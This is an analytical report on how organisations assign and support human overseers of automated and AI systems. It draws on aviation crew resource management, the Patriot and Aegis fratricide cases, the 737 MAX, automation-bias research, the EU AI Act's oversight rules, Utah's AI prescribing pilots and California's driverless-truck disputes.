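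In July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to treat small drones as consumable supplies and let lower-level commanders buy them directly. That December the Pentagon announced a $1 billion programme to buy small attack drones in stages, starting with about 30,000.

The services have responded differently, according to *The Future Hands shaping the US's Unmanned Arsenal*, a 2025 Hoover Institution podcast episode. The Army gives commercial drones to ordinary units and lets soldiers find out what they are useful for. This suits a service that sees the soldier as the centre of war, because the drones help infantry units without replacing them. Long-range missiles have fewer advocates in the Army, and Air Force supporters have criticised its missile programmes for intruding on the role of bombers.

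In the Navy, the commanders who want unmanned craft do not control the budget. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, wants swarms of unmanned craft to disrupt a Chinese attack on Taiwan. But Navy offices in Washington decide what to buy, and they also want a larger fleet of crewed ships. The Navy's 2025 budget included just over $300 million for unmanned vessels.

Schneider expected the Marines to adopt cheap drones most readily, because they take pride in adapting to any mission and have no single type of machine to defend. However, the Navy controls much of the Marines' equipment budget.

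The theory predicts that, once the pressure eases, a service will drop weapons that were forced on it. So the best evidence about these programmes will come from later budgets, in which the services have to choose between small drones and their own priorities.

### Promotion paths and Ukraine's drone branch

A service can buy new machines and still have no officers whose careers depend on using them well. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Rosen argued that, in peacetime, a service changes how it fights when respected senior officers create a promotion path for younger officers who practise the new method. The change takes about a generation, because the younger officers have to rise high enough to lead the service.

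One of Rosen's main examples is American naval aviation between the world wars. Admiral William Moffett, who had commanded a battleship, protected the aviators' careers, and a 1926 law reserved command of aircraft carriers for them. An officer could therefore specialise in flying and still hope to become an admiral.

Schneider and Macdonald's *The Hand Behind Unmanned* is more about how a weapon gets funded, and it gives wars and outsiders a large part in that. Rosen is more helpful on whether a service learns to use the weapon well and keeps improving it. The Predator shows why both stages matter, since the Air Force bought the aircraft in large numbers long before it gave the crews their own career path.

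In the 1960s, Navy destroyers used an unmanned helicopter called DASH to hunt submarines. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Unmanned Future Threatens Pilot Identity* (2022) recounts that aviators did not want to be involved with it. Surface officers flew it as a side duty for a few months at a time, often with little training. Congress stopped funding the programme once crewed helicopters could do the job. Better helicopters were reason enough to stop, but part-time operators had little chance to show what DASH could do.

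The Navy is giving the MQ-25 dedicated operators, which is an improvement. They are warrant officers, technical specialists who rank below ordinary commissioned officers and rarely go on to senior command. The article warns that pilots may treat them as outsiders and urges the Navy to give them a viable career. Rosen's theory also suggests that if no MQ-25 operator can become an admiral, the aircraft will have few experienced advocates when the Navy decides whether to use it for more than refueling fighters.

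Ukraine has created a separate military branch for drone operators, the Unmanned Systems Forces, with its own headquarters and commander. President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered its creation in February 2024. Drone crews had been serving in brigades whose commanders usually came from the infantry or other older specialties. A separate branch can judge operators by their skill with drones and promote them to lead larger drone units.

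The first commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, Vadym Sukharevsky, had led a motorised infantry brigade. Robert Brovdi replaced him in June 2025. Brovdi was a businessman who had joined up in 2022 and built one of Ukraine's best-known drone units, so drone operators could now see someone from their own field leading the branch.

One wartime appointment does not establish a lasting career path, and Ukraine was skilled with drones before the branch existed. Rosen thought that wars were usually too short for new promotion paths to take effect, and that wartime innovation depended more on new ways of measuring success. Ukraine also has such a measure. Units earn points for confirmed hits and can exchange them for equipment. The points may have done as much as the new branch to spread good methods.

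Infantry need drones close at hand and may wait longer for help if the drones belong to a separate branch. Many Ukrainian crews still serve in ordinary brigades for this reason. The separate branch will face its greatest difficulty after the war, when budgets shrink and drone officers have to compete with infantry and artillery officers for the most senior posts.

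## What makes an operator willing and able to overrule a machine

A good career path can attract capable supervisors, but they may still fail to stop a machine when it goes wrong. To overrule it, an operator must know what it does and when it fails, have recent practice at judging situations without it, and have enough time to act and enough standing for others to accept the objection. These conditions depend on one another. A crew with little practice, for example, needs more time. Bainbridge explained how monitoring a machine leaves operators with less practice. Employers and manufacturers largely decide how much operators know and whether anyone listens to them.

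### Two captains who missed their crews' warnings

Airlines learned how differences in standing affect a crew from accidents in which someone needed to overrule a captain rather than a machine. The difference in standing between two crew members is called the authority gradient. When it is steep, the junior crew member may keep quiet or the senior one may not listen.

On 27 March 1977 a KLM Boeing 747 started its takeoff at Tenerife, in the Canary Islands, while a Pan Am 747 was still taxiing along the same runway in low cloud. The collision killed 583 people and remains the deadliest accident in aviation history. The cockpit recording, reproduced in the FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, shows that about half a minute before the takeoff began, the copilot pointed out to the captain that they had no clearance. The captain told him to ask for it. The controller then gave them a route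 to fly after takeoff, but not permission to take off, and the captain opened the throttles while the copilot was still reading the route back.

This time the copilot did not object. He told the tower that they were "now at take-off", and the controller, who thought he meant they were in position, told them to stand by. Pan Am transmitted at the same moment, and the overlap made both messages hard to hear in the KLM cockpit. The flight engineer heard a later exchange and asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was off the runway. The captain emphatically said yes, nobody challenged him further, and the two aircraft collided about 13 seconds later.

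The Spanish investigators suggested that the captain's "great prestige" may have made it hard for the others to imagine that he could be so wrong. *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), by Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, names the captain's actions as the fundamental cause, beginning with his takeoff without clearance. He was also under pressure to leave because visibility was getting worse and a three-month-old Dutch law exposed captains to fines, prison or the loss of their licence if their crews exceeded strict limits on working hours.

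The second accident developed much more slowly. On 28 December 1978 United Airlines Flight 173, a DC-8 approaching Portland, Oregon, had a problem with its landing gear. The captain circled at 5,000 feet while the crew investigated and prepared the passengers for a rough landing. According to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, the aircraft had about an hour of fuel when it began to circle. After 38 minutes the captain proposed to take another 15 minutes, and the flight engineer told him that this would "really run us low on fuel".

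A check at 17:57 found 4,000 pounds of fuel, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61 N8082U, Thursday 28 December 1978*. The aircraft was burning about 220 pounds a minute, so it could fly for about 18 more minutes. It crashed in a Portland suburb at about 18:15 with all four engines stopped, killing ten of the 189 people on board.

In Portland Monthly's *The 1978 Burnside Airplane Crash* (2013), a retired United pilot said that many captains of the time had come from the military and were "very independent, even tyrannical". But the crew may also have misunderstood how little time they had. The flight engineer seemed as surprised as the captain when the engines failed, and said there had been 5,000 pounds of fuel in the tank. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the captain for not monitoring the fuel, and found that the other two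 crew members had either not grasped the danger or not managed to get their concern across to him.

Both aircraft carried a flight engineer, the third crew position that American unions had fought over for thirty years. Each engineer raised the crucial point, but his captain did not act on it. A third crew member can therefore notice a problem without making the flight much safer.

### What crew resource management teaches

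After the Portland crash, the NTSB asked the FAA to have airlines teach "participative management for Captains and assertiveness training for other cockpit crewmembers", according to the FAA's *Accident Board Recommendations*. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and United introduced the first programme in 1981. Other airlines followed, and the FAA later made the training compulsory. The training is now called crew resource management (CRM).

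The FAA's *Crew Resource Management Training* (2004) describes a training programme with three components. Pilots first learn the ideas in a classroom, including how to communicate, divide up tasks and make decisions. They then practise as a full crew in a simulator, each in their usual role, and watch a recording of themselves afterwards. The FAA suggests erasing the tapes so that people speak candidly. Finally, they repeat the training regularly. The FAA also wants airlines' manuals to make clear that pilots will suffer no consequences for appropriately questioning a colleague's decision.

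CRM training tries to raise the standing of the pilot who monitors. In the same 2004 guidance, the FAA replaced the term "pilot not flying" with "pilot monitoring", which describes the second pilot by what he does rather than by the prized task he is not doing. CRM also covers how crews deal with automated systems, since a pilot who notices the autopilot behaving oddly usually has to convince a colleague.

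According to a summary of *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, pilots dismissed the earliest courses, which included games unrelated to flying, as "charm school", and later ones as psycho-babble. Their complaint had some merit, and the training later dealt more directly with flying. But captains also had something to lose from training that invited junior crew members to question them.

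### What evaluations of the training found

CRM has a clearer effect on pilots' attitudes and their behaviour in training than on the accident rate. In *Team training in the skies*, Salas, Burke and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of CRM training. Trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and behaved more as the instructors wanted, but the reviewers could not establish whether airlines became safer. Accidents are too rare for most airlines to measure a change, and aircraft, air traffic control and warning systems were improving at the same time.

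The FAA reports that pilots also tend to return to their old attitudes if airlines do not repeat the training. *Outcomes of Crew Resource Management Training* found that a minority of participants came out with worse attitudes than they had gone in with, partly because of their personalities and partly because of how their training group behaved. CRM has since been adopted on ships, in nuclear plants and on oil rigs, but *How Did Crew Resource Management Take-Off Outside of the Cockpit?* (Havinga, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) found mostly weak evaluations there and no clear link to better safety.

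The most direct evidence comes from cockpit recordings of accidents. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) examined 172 transcripts, with more than 14,000 turns of conversation, to find where someone raised a safety concern and how the others responded. Crew members had spoken up in all but two of the accidents. Colleagues listened less to junior crew than to senior crew. People who got a poor response raised fewer concerns, although this explained only about 4 per cent of the variation between transcripts.

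After about 1981, when CRM began, crews in these accidents listened better but raised concerns less often. Noort and colleagues suggest that crews don't need to repeat a concern when the captain listens the first time. Some crews may also have avoided accidents by speaking up, which would have kept them out of a dataset that contains only accidents. The changes appeared only at airlines from countries with low "power distance", where people are less accepting of unequal authority. This fits the idea that CRM works best where the authority gradient is already shallow, but the researchers assigned each airline its country's score and did not know the pilots' own backgrounds.

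Surveys suggest that crew members often stay quiet on ordinary flights. In *Silence that may kill* (2012), 1,751 crew members reported keeping quiet in half of the situations in which they could have spoken up, mainly because of operational pressure or fear of damaging a relationship or being punished. In *The Persistence of Safety Silence* (Perkins, 2022), two-thirds of the 822 airline pilots surveyed said that as first officers they hesitated to raise a safety concern between one and ten times a year. These results are compatible with the recordings, because a first officer may let a doubtful decision pass on a normal day and still shout when the aircraft is about to crash.

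Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues (1998), in *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, argue that this behaviour comes from rank itself rather than from domineering captains or timid first officers. People expect the higher-ranking person to be more competent and so defer to them, as they do in many other groups. If that is right, choosing bolder first officers will not solve the problem. *Flight Crew Teamwork and Decision-Making* gives some support to this view. It found that in most serious airline events between 2000 and 2020 the captain was flying and the first officer was monitoring, which leaves the lower-ranking pilot to correct the higher-ranking one. But captains may also take the controls more often when conditions are difficult, which would explain part of the pattern.

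### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an account by John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s and led the Army Research Laboratory's study of what went wrong.

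A Patriot engagement begins when the radar detects an object and the software classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The crew combine this with other information to decide whether the object is hostile and whether the rules allow them to fire. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can abort the missile in flight in either mode.

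Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to fight the opening minutes of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where almost anything it detected would have been an enemy warhead. Patriot covers lower, busier airspace, where its software can easily mistake one object for another, and the mode gives operators few chances to influence a decision short of stopping it. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. It changed its mind after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army was very pleased with the results.

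In March 2003 a US Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen aboard the jet. Britain's Ministry of Defence later concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, which would have left the operators without a signal that might have saved the aircraft.

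Commanders then tried to give themselves a chance to check targets before firing. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In April the radar produced a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later traced to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare to fire, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The missile hit the F-18 and killed its pilot.

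The standby rule provided extra time, but it worked only if the person giving the order knew which mode the batteries were in and what "ready" would do. The director either did not know or forgot in the rush. Hawley counts these two losses among 11 engagements in the war.

### Training and job rotation in the Patriot units

Hawley blames the Army's preparation of its crews more than the crews themselves. After 1991 it staffed Patriot with less experienced operators and gave them less training, which aimed at getting soldiers certified and onto the duty roster. The Army's own inquiry criticised the training for "rote drills" at the expense of critical thinking. An operator who has only rehearsed standard cases is poorly prepared when the screen shows something unusual. The Army had also taught crews to trust the system without question.

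Routine personnel policy made this worse. The Army moves soldiers between jobs to broaden their experience and fill gaps elsewhere, so Patriot operators left the console before they became experts on a complicated machine. The policy would have had this effect even if nobody had looked down on the work.

Even an expert would have found the job hard. The general who asked for the investigation described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are so bad at this kind of monitoring that expecting them to do it reliably may be unreasonable. He adds that an automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if a human is in control according to regulations.

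Hawley has a stake in this account, since he had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper and nobody had listened. But one of the Army's lead investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The evidence is weaker on how much better crews would have done with longer training. Nobody compared experienced and inexperienced crews facing the same false track, and both losses also involved faulty information that more practice might not have exposed in time.

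The Army responded by adding checks before firing and teaching operators to question the system's classifications. It did not lengthen training much, and when Hawley wrote, crews still changed jobs too soon. During tests of new software, they kept making similar mistakes when events did not follow the script.

The Air Force, which controls Patriot's use in war, went further and banned Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The ban would prevent some mistakes, but a ballistic missile can hit before permission is given. Hawley thinks the rule took Patriot out of combat. He also accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm a crew who insist on approving each shot, so operators can trust a machine too little as well as too much.

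### The Navy's Aegis crews

The Navy's Aegis system defends ships against similar threats, and writers on military AI often cite it as the better example. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes how crews use it. Before a mission, the crew write rules, called doctrine, that set which objects Aegis may engage and how much it may do without a person. The settings run from manual control to a mode that fires automatically at anything matching the rules, and a single switch can block every launch. Writing the rules forces the crew to think in advance about when they would trust the machine.

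Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) also compare the two services in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and they argue that an organisation can build it into its training and doctrine. In their account, the Army encouraged reliance on Patriot's automatic mode, while the Navy relied primarily on the captain's judgement. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a ship's captain has a large crew in one place and direct authority over the weapons, whereas Patriot batteries are scattered and take orders from a distant headquarters.

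The Navy's approach did not prevent the worst Aegis accident. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. About seven minutes later the *Vincennes* shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

In this case the machine was right on the most important points. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But sailors reported a military code and told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Fogarty thought stress and the expectation of an attack had led them to misread their data. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the reports of a diving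 fighter continued and Rogers gave permission to fire.

The captain's authority did not help, because his own crew were giving him bad information. The display also made their mistake more likely, because the large screens did not show altitude. Someone had to read changing numbers on a small screen and work out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes the disaster partly to failures in how the Navy developed and bought the software. Better equipment or a different reading of the situation could have corrected the crew's mistake. The commander of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, had tracked the same aircraft and decided it was no threat.

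A later accident shows that the Navy could train crews much less carefully to steer a ship than to fire its missiles. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, also an Aegis ship, collided with a tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. According to *Machine Failing*, the Navy first blamed the crew, and later investigations pointed to the ship's navigation software. The Navy's own review criticised designers for adding automation without considering operators who had trained on older equipment.

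### What Boeing did not tell 737 MAX pilots

Patriot operators knew that their system had an automatic mode, but the first pilots of Boeing's 737 MAX did not know that software could push their aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added this software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because the MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted farther forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal part of the tail.

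MCAS relied on one sensor on the side of the nose that measured the angle of the oncoming air. If the sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down. A pilot could counter this with a switch on the control column, but a few seconds after the pilot stopped, MCAS could push down again. Pilots could stop MCAS for good with two switches between their seats, which cut electric power to the tail.

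On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in Indonesia. The pilots repeatedly counteracted it but didn't use the cutoff switches, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. The aircraft had developed the same fault the day before, but that day's crew used the switches and landed safely. Bloomberg reported that an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat had worked out what to do. A crew could therefore save the aircraft without knowing about MCAS, although it seems to have helped that someone in the cockpit was not busy flying.

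Boeing had a commercial reason to say little about MCAS. Airlines wanted a MAX that their existing 737 pilots could fly after a short course on a computer, because simulator sessions cost money and take pilots off the schedule. The US House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft (2020) found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million on each MAX if its pilots needed simulator training. It also cites minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that describing MCAS as a new function could increase the training and certification requirements. Boeing later asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed without knowing how powerful the system had become.

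Boeing defended the decision by arguing that pilots did not need to understand MCAS. It said a fault would look like a runaway stabiliser, a known problem in which the tail keeps moving on its own, and pilots had already learned to use the cutoff switches for that. This is a serious argument, because a manual that described every piece of software would be useless in an emergency. But MCAS moved the tail in bursts and stopped when the pilot responded, and other warnings added to the confusion. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. The House committee found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

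Knowledge alone was not enough either. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines of the procedure, and Boeing told them about MCAS. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 faced the same fault and did cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the hand wheel that moves the tail. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. American investigators thought the crew should also have reduced thrust, which would have made the wheel easier to turn. Practice in a simulator might have taught them to do this.

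Cost explains Boeing's secrecy about MCAS better than any professional culture does. Pilots had not asked for less training, and after the first 737 MAX crash, American Airlines' pilots complained angrily to Boeing that nobody had told them about the system. When the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required simulator training for every pilot and a redesigned MCAS that compares two sensors.

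### Do officers and the public trust AI advice?

Accidents show how trust in a machine can fail but give little evidence of how often people trust one too much, which experiments can measure. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simple flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those who had only the gauges. When the aid gave wrong advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. The students had nothing at stake, so these figures do not predict how a trained crew would behave.

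Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had about 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, a task closer to Patriot's. Participants made a first choice, saw advice from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser seemed and how hard the task was.

People who knew least about AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice than to follow it too readily. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with limited skill overestimate their ability. The pattern suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make an operator more likely to trust it too much. However, the study compared people who already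 differed in their knowledge and did not test the effect of training.

In a 2023 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and scholar, reported on a survey of officers at the Army and Naval war colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. The officers generally had little trust in AI-enhanced weapons, and their trust varied with the level of the decision and with whether a human oversaw the machine. Some supported using weapons they said they did not trust, which Lushenko calls a trust paradox.

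Officers who think AI weapons are unreliable may still want them if they expect China to use them, so scepticism on a questionnaire may not protect anyone. A sceptical officer who has accepted the weapon, sees a missile on the screen and has 30 seconds to decide could act much like one who trusts it. Neither survey answers nor civilians' choices in an online task can settle how officers would act under fire. The Patriot crews show that what a service teaches its operators to trust can matter more than their private opinions.

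### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, investigators often find that an operator could in theory have stopped the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist M. C. Elish (2019) argues that this leads people to blame the person nearest to the failure, even when that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish writes that the human operator of a complex automated system may similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

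The Patriot director fits the description well. The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unjust, because the board knew the outcome and the director had done what the Army trained him to do. The 737 MAX case is more mixed. Some early commentary blamed the Lion Air and Ethiopian pilots, but Boeing later paid heavily in fines and compensation. American prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, the Boeing pilot who had dealt with the FAA over the manual. A jury acquitted him in 2022.

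The main reply to Elish is that many operators have real control, and that excusing them would remove a reason to stay alert. Someone who accepts the job of watching a dangerous machine also accepts a duty to do it. If the operator is excused and the manufacturer can still blame the operator, victims may also find that nobody is responsible.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 supports both sides. A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone and would probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. She therefore had enough time and control to be partly responsible. But Uber had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking when Uber's software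 was driving, and did little to check whether drivers were paying attention. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

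## Who is given the job of overseeing AI

Uber decided how many people sat in its test cars, whom it hired and how closely it supervised them. Most organisations that use AI have similar freedom to choose their overseers, but legislators and occupations can limit it. Legislators can set requirements for the job, licensing can reserve decisions for members of a profession, and a union can bargain or lobby for a guaranteed post. Inside a company, a group of employees can also gain enough standing that managers act on its warnings. Any of these routes may put a capable person in charge, but the post may instead go to whoever had the power to claim it.

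### The European Union's requirements

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act sets rules for human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as AI that screens job applicants, scores people for credit or helps officials examine asylum claims. The company that builds such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The organisation that uses it must choose those people and support them.

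The system must enable an overseer to do five things:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when something is wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state

When AI identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities on the grounds that the check is disproportionate, and these authorities are likely to be among the main users.

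The Act is much vaguer about who qualifies. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* reproduces an explanatory passage calling for overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority". The Act requires no exam or licence and does not reserve the job for any occupation. A bank could appoint a credit officer with 20 years' experience or a clerk who has taken an afternoon's course. Specialists interviewed by the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, for *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* added that an overseer needs the wisdom to know when to question a decision, which is harder to specify as a job requirement.

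Authority may be the hardest of the three for an employer to provide. An overseer has little authority if a manager must approve every override, or if the employer measures performance by cases closed per hour.

An earlier European law has already led to a dispute over whether human overseers had a real role. EU data-protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone. Several Uber drivers invoked it after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its employees had reviewed the decisions. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic.

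Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it when the technical standards meant to help companies comply were running late. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The delay gives professions, software companies and training firms more time to argue for a definition of competence that matches what they already offer.

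Article 14 of the EU AI Act describes the abilities an overseer needs and leaves the employer to choose someone who has them. This prevents an occupation from winning the work through lobbying alone. But an overseer whose employer wants a doubtful output approved has no professional body to turn to. The Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but not to get their agreement.

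### When AI needs a clinician's signature

Licensing laws limit whom an employer can choose for some jobs. A hospital cannot let a clerk prescribe medicine, however well trained, because the law reserves prescribing for doctors and certain other clinicians. In the United States, rules on whether AI needs a clinician's approval vary by task and state.

| Task | Clinician's role |
|---|---|
| Detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs | None in reading the image. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a program to do this in 2018 |
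| Sending a patient clinical information written by AI | California requires a notice that AI wrote it, unless a licensed clinician has reviewed it |
| Refusing insurance cover as medically unnecessary | California requires a doctor or another qualified clinician to decide |
| Psychotherapy | Illinois bars AI from conducting it and requires a licensed professional to approve any treatment recommendation from AI |
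| Renewing a prescription | A licensed prescriber must normally approve it, but Utah has waived this for a pilot |
| Issuing a first prescription for acne | Utah allows AI to do this in a pilot, with doctors reviewing every case |

The eye program answers one narrow question. Its makers measured its accuracy in a trial that enrolled 900 patients, where it detected about 87 per cent of those with the disease and cleared about 90 per cent of those without it. An eye specialist then examines the patients it flags. These are good reasons to trust it without a doctor's signature. But the program is also used in general clinics, where eye specialists were not examining these patients anyway, so it took little work from anyone who might have objected.

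Prescribing is closer to the centre of doctors' jurisdiction. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Utah was the first state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor. State and federal law do not technically allow this. But Utah waived the requirements, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026).

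Doctronic, the company running the pilot, started in January 2026 with about 190 common medicines. Under the original plan, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the AI would then handle renewals alone. That is enough to reveal a common fault but not a rare one. Even if the doctors found no serious errors, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2 per cent (three divided by 250, a standard rule for the upper limit with 95 per cent confidence). At that rate, a million renewals would include 12,000 serious errors.

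Doctronic had also compared its AI with clinicians in 500 online consultations. The AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of cases, and its treatment plan was compatible in 99 per cent. The company ran this comparison itself, and it covered new complaints rather than prescription renewals. The Utah pilots are not randomised trials either. A randomised trial could assign patients to the AI or to their usual doctor's office, then count missed drug interactions and days without medicine, since a slow renewal can also harm a patient.

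Constantin reported in July that Utah's medical board wanted the Doctronic pilot halted. In October, the state approved a more ambitious pilot, which allows Nolla Health's AI to write initial acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review and prices starting at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Doctors must still review every case (KLIF, 2026, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*). At a starting price of $4.99, the company may not be able to pay for much of a doctor's time per patient.

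*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that four companies were running or preparing pilots and that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Medical licences gave doctors a strong claim to this work, but the state had created that claim and could also suspend it.

Doctors' organisations want physicians to stay in charge without being blamed for software failures. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which implies that the technology assists a doctor. Its policy is also that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability when those systems fail. These two positions work well together if the doctor can judge the system's output. But if the doctor's approval is only a formality, making the developer liable protects the doctor and adds little safety for the patient.

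Nurses have less control over which systems a hospital buys, so their unions have focused on bargaining and on the right to reject a machine's recommendation. National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, wants employers to prove that AI is safe before they use it and to negotiate over how it is introduced. In the union's 2024 survey, 60 per cent of respondents did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when adopting AI. The respondents may have been more worried than other nurses, but the result shows why the union wants more than a promise that a nurse will remain in the loop. Oregon has barred AI from using the title of nurse, but the ban does not determine who does the work.

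Medical licensing requires doctors to know which drugs interact dangerously and when a symptom suggests a more serious problem, but it does not test whether they can find the occasional bad prescription renewal among hundreds of good ones. A pharmacist might do that as well as a doctor, and a nurse who knows the patient might notice something that neither would. Laws that require a doctor's signature usually do so because doctors had the right to make the decision before AI arrived, and nobody appears to have first compared how well doctors, pharmacists and nurses do the checking.

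### A human operator in the truck

Truck drivers need a commercial licence, but they have no professional board that can reserve driving for humans, so their unions have turned to legislatures. In 2023 California's legislature passed AB 316 by large majorities. The bill would have required a human safety operator aboard every self-driving vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that state agencies already had the power to write suitable rules, and vetoed a similar bill in 2024.

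California began to allow tests of self-driving heavy trucks on public roads in April 2026 (Herger, *US Drivers' Union Sues California DMV About Autonomous Truck Regulation*, 2026). The new rules let companies apply for permits to test and eventually deploy trucks with no driver, and the Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, sued the Department of Motor Vehicles over them (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). The union filed its suit on 5 August, and within two weeks the department had given the first test permit to the company Kodiak.

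Reports differ on how many jobs the union expects to disappear. Bonk (2026), in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, gives about 400,000, while Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026) gives 200,000. Either number depends on how fast driverless trucks spread. The R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), an opinion article from a free-market think tank, calls the lawsuit obstructionist and argues that the union once adapted to new technology.

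The union's safety case is stronger than its critics suggest. A loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, so a software error can kill people in other vehicles. Drivers also inspect the truck, secure the load, deal with burst tyres and put out warning triangles after a breakdown, so an operator aboard a driverless truck would have more to do than the idle third pilot in a 737. The 2023 bill would also have let California reconsider the requirement after studying the evidence, though not before 2029, which makes it more plausible that safety was part of the motive.

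Companies answer with crash data, which are much better for robotaxis than for trucks. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked for the robotaxi company Waymo, found that its cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The human figure is an estimate, because many minor crashes go unreported and Waymo chose where its cars drove. But these problems don't easily explain such a large difference, which weakens the argument that every autonomous vehicle needs a driver to be safe.

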